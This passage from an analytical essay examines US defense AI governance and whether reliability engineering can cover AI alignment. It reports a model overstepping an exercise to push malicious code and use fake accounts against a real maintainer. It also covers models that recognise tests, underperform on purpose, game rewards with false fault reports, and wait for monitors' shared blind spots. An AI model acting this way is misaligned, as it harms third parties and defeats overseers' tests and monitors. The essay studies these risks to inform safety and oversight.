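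Congress has gone further than the agencies by ordering the Pentagon, in Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists quarterly meetings and a report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Lawfare and ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* describes the committee's four main tasks.

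- Forecast how AI will develop.
- Assess what adversaries are doing with it.
- Analyze the threats it could pose.
- Write policies for adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, including for systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Only one Pentagon body, a steering committee, has legal duties that explicitly include the risks of AI far more advanced than today's drones and chatbots. An earlier Senate bill, introduced by Mike Rounds in 2025, called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. But its tasks would allow very different reports. It could ask what to do if an agent resisted correction, or it could treat AGI as a weapon that China might build first and recommend moving faster.

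The committee is also better evidence of Congress's concern than of the Pentagon's, since the Pentagon has to obey the law either way. The same act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and many of them focus on speeding up adoption, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analyzed it for an organization that studies AI law. One of the other provisions requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models. Officials have to assess major systems by 2028, according to AGORA. By then the department could have replaced its models many times under Hegseth's 30-day rule.

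### A new name for AI

President Trump's order of September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "superintelligence" the government's name for AI in general. The order might look like a major change in how the government thinks about AI, because researchers who worry about catastrophic misalignment have long used the word for systems that far surpass people.

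Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) notes that the order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. A program that sorts email could therefore count as superintelligence. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft an updated definition for Congress. A definition limited to systems that outperform people would be more informative than the name, because officials could write separate rules for those systems.

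In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond, who directs superintelligence policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the best case for taking the term "superintelligence" seriously. He argues that persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts are a distinct category with distinct dangers. But his argument supports using the word selectively. He advises administrations not to confuse "any old algorithm" with superintelligence, and the order confuses the two.

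The name would also appeal to officials who aren't worried. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents the technology as a race the country intends to win and doesn't mention alignment or loss of control. Suppose there was a 50% chance that officials would adopt the term if they feared superhuman AI, and a 40% chance if they only wanted to sound ambitious. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of fear from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The inputs are guesses, but any two numbers in a similar ratio would give a similar result.

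The order also applied to the whole executive branch, so it isn't evidence that DARPA or DOE reassessed anything. A change in an official's duties would be better evidence. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, whose mandate includes protecting Americans' interests and keeping the country ahead. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Hegseth's January memo had put the holder of that post in charge of the Barrier Removal Board.

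### Classified work

Public documents give an incomplete picture of both agencies. The January memo and NSPM-11 both provide for classified annexes, and the details of DARPA's Bordeaux program, DOE's nuclear tests and the NSA's hacking tests are also mostly secret. One of these efforts could be testing whether an agent resists shutdown, and outsiders wouldn't know.

It is hard to say how much classified work should change the conclusion. The classified efforts that officials have described in public concern weapons, intelligence and hacking, so the rest may well be similar. Officials would have good reasons to keep test results for a company's model secret, but less reason to hide that they worry about loss of control. DARPA openly discusses deceptive agents in AI Forge's agenda.

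Public documents can also exaggerate an agency's interest in alignment. DARPA wrote the agenda partly to attract university researchers, many of whom already use terms like "goal misgeneralization" and "scalable oversight". The projects it funds will be more reliable evidence, because DARPA will have to choose between applicants who want to study deception and those who want to make agents more accurate.

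## Whether reliability engineering would be enough

The case for treating alignment as reliability engineering has two premises and a conclusion.

1. When an AI system is misaligned, it departs from its specification.
2. Engineers can find such departures and put a limit on how often they happen, whatever causes them.
3. Reliability engineering therefore covers alignment.

This argument is worth taking seriously, partly because some people who work on alignment define it similarly. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI (2026), defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended". The argument works for a taxiing network, which has a written limit and can't distinguish a test from real use, but it gets weaker as systems become more capable.

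### A lander that worked as designed

One objection to the premise about specifications comes from safety engineering. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson of MIT traces almost all software-related aerospace accidents to flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. The software behaved as its designers intended, but that behavior was unsafe. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section called "Confusing Safety with Reliability".

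The Mars Polar Lander, launched in January 1999, is a good example, although investigators could establish only the most likely cause of its loss. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. The sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't describe it, so the programmers didn't allow for it. The software apparently registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 meters up, and the lander hit the surface at 22 meters a second.

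A tester working only from those requirements would have had no reason to simulate the false signal, and could have recorded 3,000 successful landings. Leveson also cites a study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors most often came from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

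The surveillance drone raises the same problem. If its specification is the reward its developers wrote, the drone meets it when it reports a false fault and stays at sea. If its specification is whatever the operators intended, the drone violates it, but nobody has written down everything they intended. Misalignment is always a departure from people's intentions, but engineers' methods need a written specification, so the argument is convincing only if the written specification is the same as what people intended.

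Engineers can narrow this gap. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) compares reliability engineering with two other general approaches to safety, system safety and industrial safety engineering. In her account of the spacecraft accidents, Leveson wants someone on every project to concentrate on what the system must not do. Specifications rarely cover this, and some standards forbid requirements in that form. For the drone, one such requirement might be that it must never report a fault its sensors haven't detected.

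Removing the hazard is better still. *Beyond Normal Accidents* recommends measures such as interlocks and simpler designs over redundancy. The drone's operators could have all fault reports come from a separate device that the agent cannot write to. That would stop the false reports whatever the agent's goal was, but only if someone had anticipated them.

### Passing a test by recognizing it

The premise that engineers can limit departures from intended behavior, whatever their cause, is doubtful for a model with evaluation awareness, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. The premise holds for a metal bracket, which breaks under the same load in a laboratory and on an aircraft.

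In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark or a working product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

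The main result is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

In an earlier study that Li and colleagues built on, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts, so they don't establish a trend. But *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognized tests better, and that the improvement followed a regular mathematical curve.

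The scores may overstate the ability somewhat. Many of the tests were short questions, while the real transcripts included a larger share of long coding sessions, so a model could partly rely on the type of task to tell them apart. Writing style also mattered, since every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

Even an imperfect ability to recognize tests could make them much less informative. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it assigns a very low probability to being tested, and therefore misbehaves on only 1% of its opportunities in tests. If the scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model with a result of 0.89 could misbehave on about 28% of its opportunities in real use, or 28 times the rate in testing. After 3,000 clean trials, the usual upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from one in 1,000 to one in 36.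 For a model with a result of 0.76, the failure rate in real use would be only about nine times the rate in testing.

This calculation is pessimistic, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test and regard the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. A model that recognizes a test also might not act on that recognition.

Some evidence suggests that models act on their awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behavior on safety tests by altering its internal signal of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a signal of this kind in all six models examined. Models also mention tests in their reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so testers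 can't rely on reading what it writes.

### When a model takes real people for part of the test

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network and had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

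In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

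In defense of reliability engineering, testing did reveal this behavior, in about a fifth of the runs, so evaluation awareness doesn't make tests useless. But the results are hard to interpret. A model may behave worse in a test than in use if it treats the scenario as unreal, or better if it acts to pass the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

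Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model can use the same reasoning to justify bad behavior when the people are real, as this one did.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the company's own models are safe enough, using a chain of claims much like an assurance case. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent more limited misalignment from causing a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

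METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

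The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. A reliability engineer would want a measured limit that still holds for the more capable system, and nobody has an accepted way to produce one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment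 benchmarks.

### Three monitors with one blind spot

Engineers often compensate for an imperfect safeguard by adding others. Suppose three monitors check the drone's fault reports, and each misses one false report in 100. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss a given false report is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as relying on the drone's own landing gear data. Each monitor then has a 0.1% chance of a shared miss and a 0.9% chance of a separate one. The chance that all three miss is about 0.001 + 0.009³, or one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than if all their misses were independent.

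A fourth monitor with the same weakness would hardly change this figure. If each monitor became ten times more accurate but still shared a tenth of its misses, the chance would fall to one in 10,000. To reach two in a million with the original monitors, engineers would have to cut the shared portion from a tenth of the misses to one in 10,000. Testing alone could hardly confirm a shared portion that small, so claims of such low risk usually depend on assuming the monitors are independent.

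The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because its main and backup guidance computers had the same weakness. Engineers had installed the backup in case of random hardware failures, but both computers received the same unexpected value and shut down, as their designers had intended. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Leveson argues that redundancy does little against design errors, and that the complexity it adds has itself caused accidents.

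An agent that works against its monitors could exploit their blind spot, which a faulty sensor would hit only by chance. If the drone has 10,000 opportunities to send a false report, all three monitors would miss it on about ten of them. A random error would rarely fall on one of those ten, but an agent that could recognize them would wait for one, so the monitors' high average detection rate would not protect against it.

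### Proofs, and assurance without trust

One reply to these objections is to rely less on testing. In 2024, Dalrymple and others proposed that developers build AI with proven safety properties. A proof about everything a system can do doesn't depend on how it behaves in tests, so evaluation awareness can't undermine it.

Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and a formal statement of what must not happen, and either could be wrong. Engineers could have proved that the Mars lander's software always cut the engines after a touchdown signal, and the lander would still have crashed. Proving that a backup autopilot can bring the drone home seems achievable, because wind and fuel consumption are fairly easy to describe. For an agent that negotiates with people or writes software for them, somebody would have to describe how those people might respond, even if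 proofs took less work to produce.

Another reply is to build an assurance case that doesn't assume the agent is trustworthy. DARPA calls for this in AI Forge's first agenda, which applies the "zero-trust" principle of computer security to an agent's own goals. The case's main claim would be that the agent can't do serious harm even if it tries. The supporting claims might be as follows.

- The agent can act only through a gateway that it can't alter.
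- The gateway refuses any action outside the agent's permissions.
- People can withdraw those permissions quickly enough to matter.
- Testers told the agent to break out, and it failed.

This design avoids much of the difficulty because nobody has to specify good intentions or detect bad ones. It would also have prevented AISI's incident, since a barrier between the exercise and the internet would have protected the software maintainer whatever the model's reasons for attacking. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. A barrier is harder to maintain when an agent's job is to work with outsiders.

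The last of the four claims is the weakest because the agent might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is one reason Anthropic's case begins with the claim that its models lack strong hidden abilities. An assurance case that does not rely on trusting the agent therefore still needs evidence of what the agent would do if it were trying, and testers have to get that evidence from the agent.

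### The complaint from safety engineers

Some safety specialists think alignment research has made military AI less safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety groups have cited speculative catastrophes and an arms race with China to justify replacing strict, established standards with vague ones. They call this "safety revisionism".

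Established standards use numerical thresholds. One common scale has four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. The least strict level allows up to one failure in 10, and the strictest at most one in 10,000. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the strictest level would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The three monitors with a shared blind spot would fail ten times too often to meet that level. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that, by contrast, a company's promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" has no threshold that anyone could check.

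They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In older industries, a safety case shows that a system meets a preset threshold for a particular use. They say that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to set the threshold. In their view, tests of a model's general abilities have a similar flaw, because performance on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can choose military targets. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

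Their example from the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, which studied how the military could use generative AI. It evaluated general capabilities, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and had not recommended them for operational use.

Much of this criticism is persuasive. A commander choosing a targeting system needs to know its error rate for that job, and research on deceptive agents won't provide it. The criticism also exposes a gap in the government's programs, since a target such as predicting test scores to within 5% doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable.

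The claim that talk of catastrophe caused the decline in standards has less support. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future, and argue that alignment research has made safety look dispensable. But someone who dismissed alignment research entirely could have made Vance's remark. Hegseth gave other reasons for cutting the Pentagon's testing office. The race with China seems a more likely influence than fear of rogue AI.

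Khlaaf and Myers West also describe AI systems' ability to act harmfully on their own as speculative. That looks less convincing after AISI's incident, in which a model attacked a real person without being told to. They could reply that an untested program with an open internet connection is an ordinary danger, which a conventional hazard analysis would have listed. This is a good reply about how to prevent the incident, but it doesn't explain how conventional tests would deal with a model that behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

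### Where the two sides disagree

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could settle them. Others are about priorities.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will capable models pursue goals their operators don't want? | Fact | Incident records and controlled experiments |
| Would conventional testing expose a model that recognizes tests? | Fact | Trials in which testers search for planted triggers |
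| Has talk of catastrophe weakened defense standards? | Fact | Records of why officials changed the standards |
| Should present harms come before possible catastrophes? | Mostly priority | Public debate, informed by estimates of both |
| Who should decide how much risk is acceptable? | Priority | Legislation |

A military AI system that kills one civilian by mistake every year causes as many deaths on average as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk of an event with many deaths. Starr thought that democracies weigh both, while military organizations and autocratic governments give too much weight to the second.

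Someone who fears catastrophic misalignment would probably first fix the system that could kill 1,000 people, especially if the accident might also leave nobody able to correct it. Khlaaf and Myers West would start with the civilians who are already dying, and they cite Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Nobody can determine by measurement which order is right, but the two sides also disagree on a question of fact, which is whether one in 1,000 is a realistic figure or an invented one.

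Starr also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and leave it to elected representatives and regulators to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of doing both themselves. Researchers worried about loss of control make a similar complaint. Cotra writes that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could verify or refute. A military buyer could ask for such claims now, each with a numerical limit, a stated use and an independent tester, without first deciding which side is right about catastrophe.
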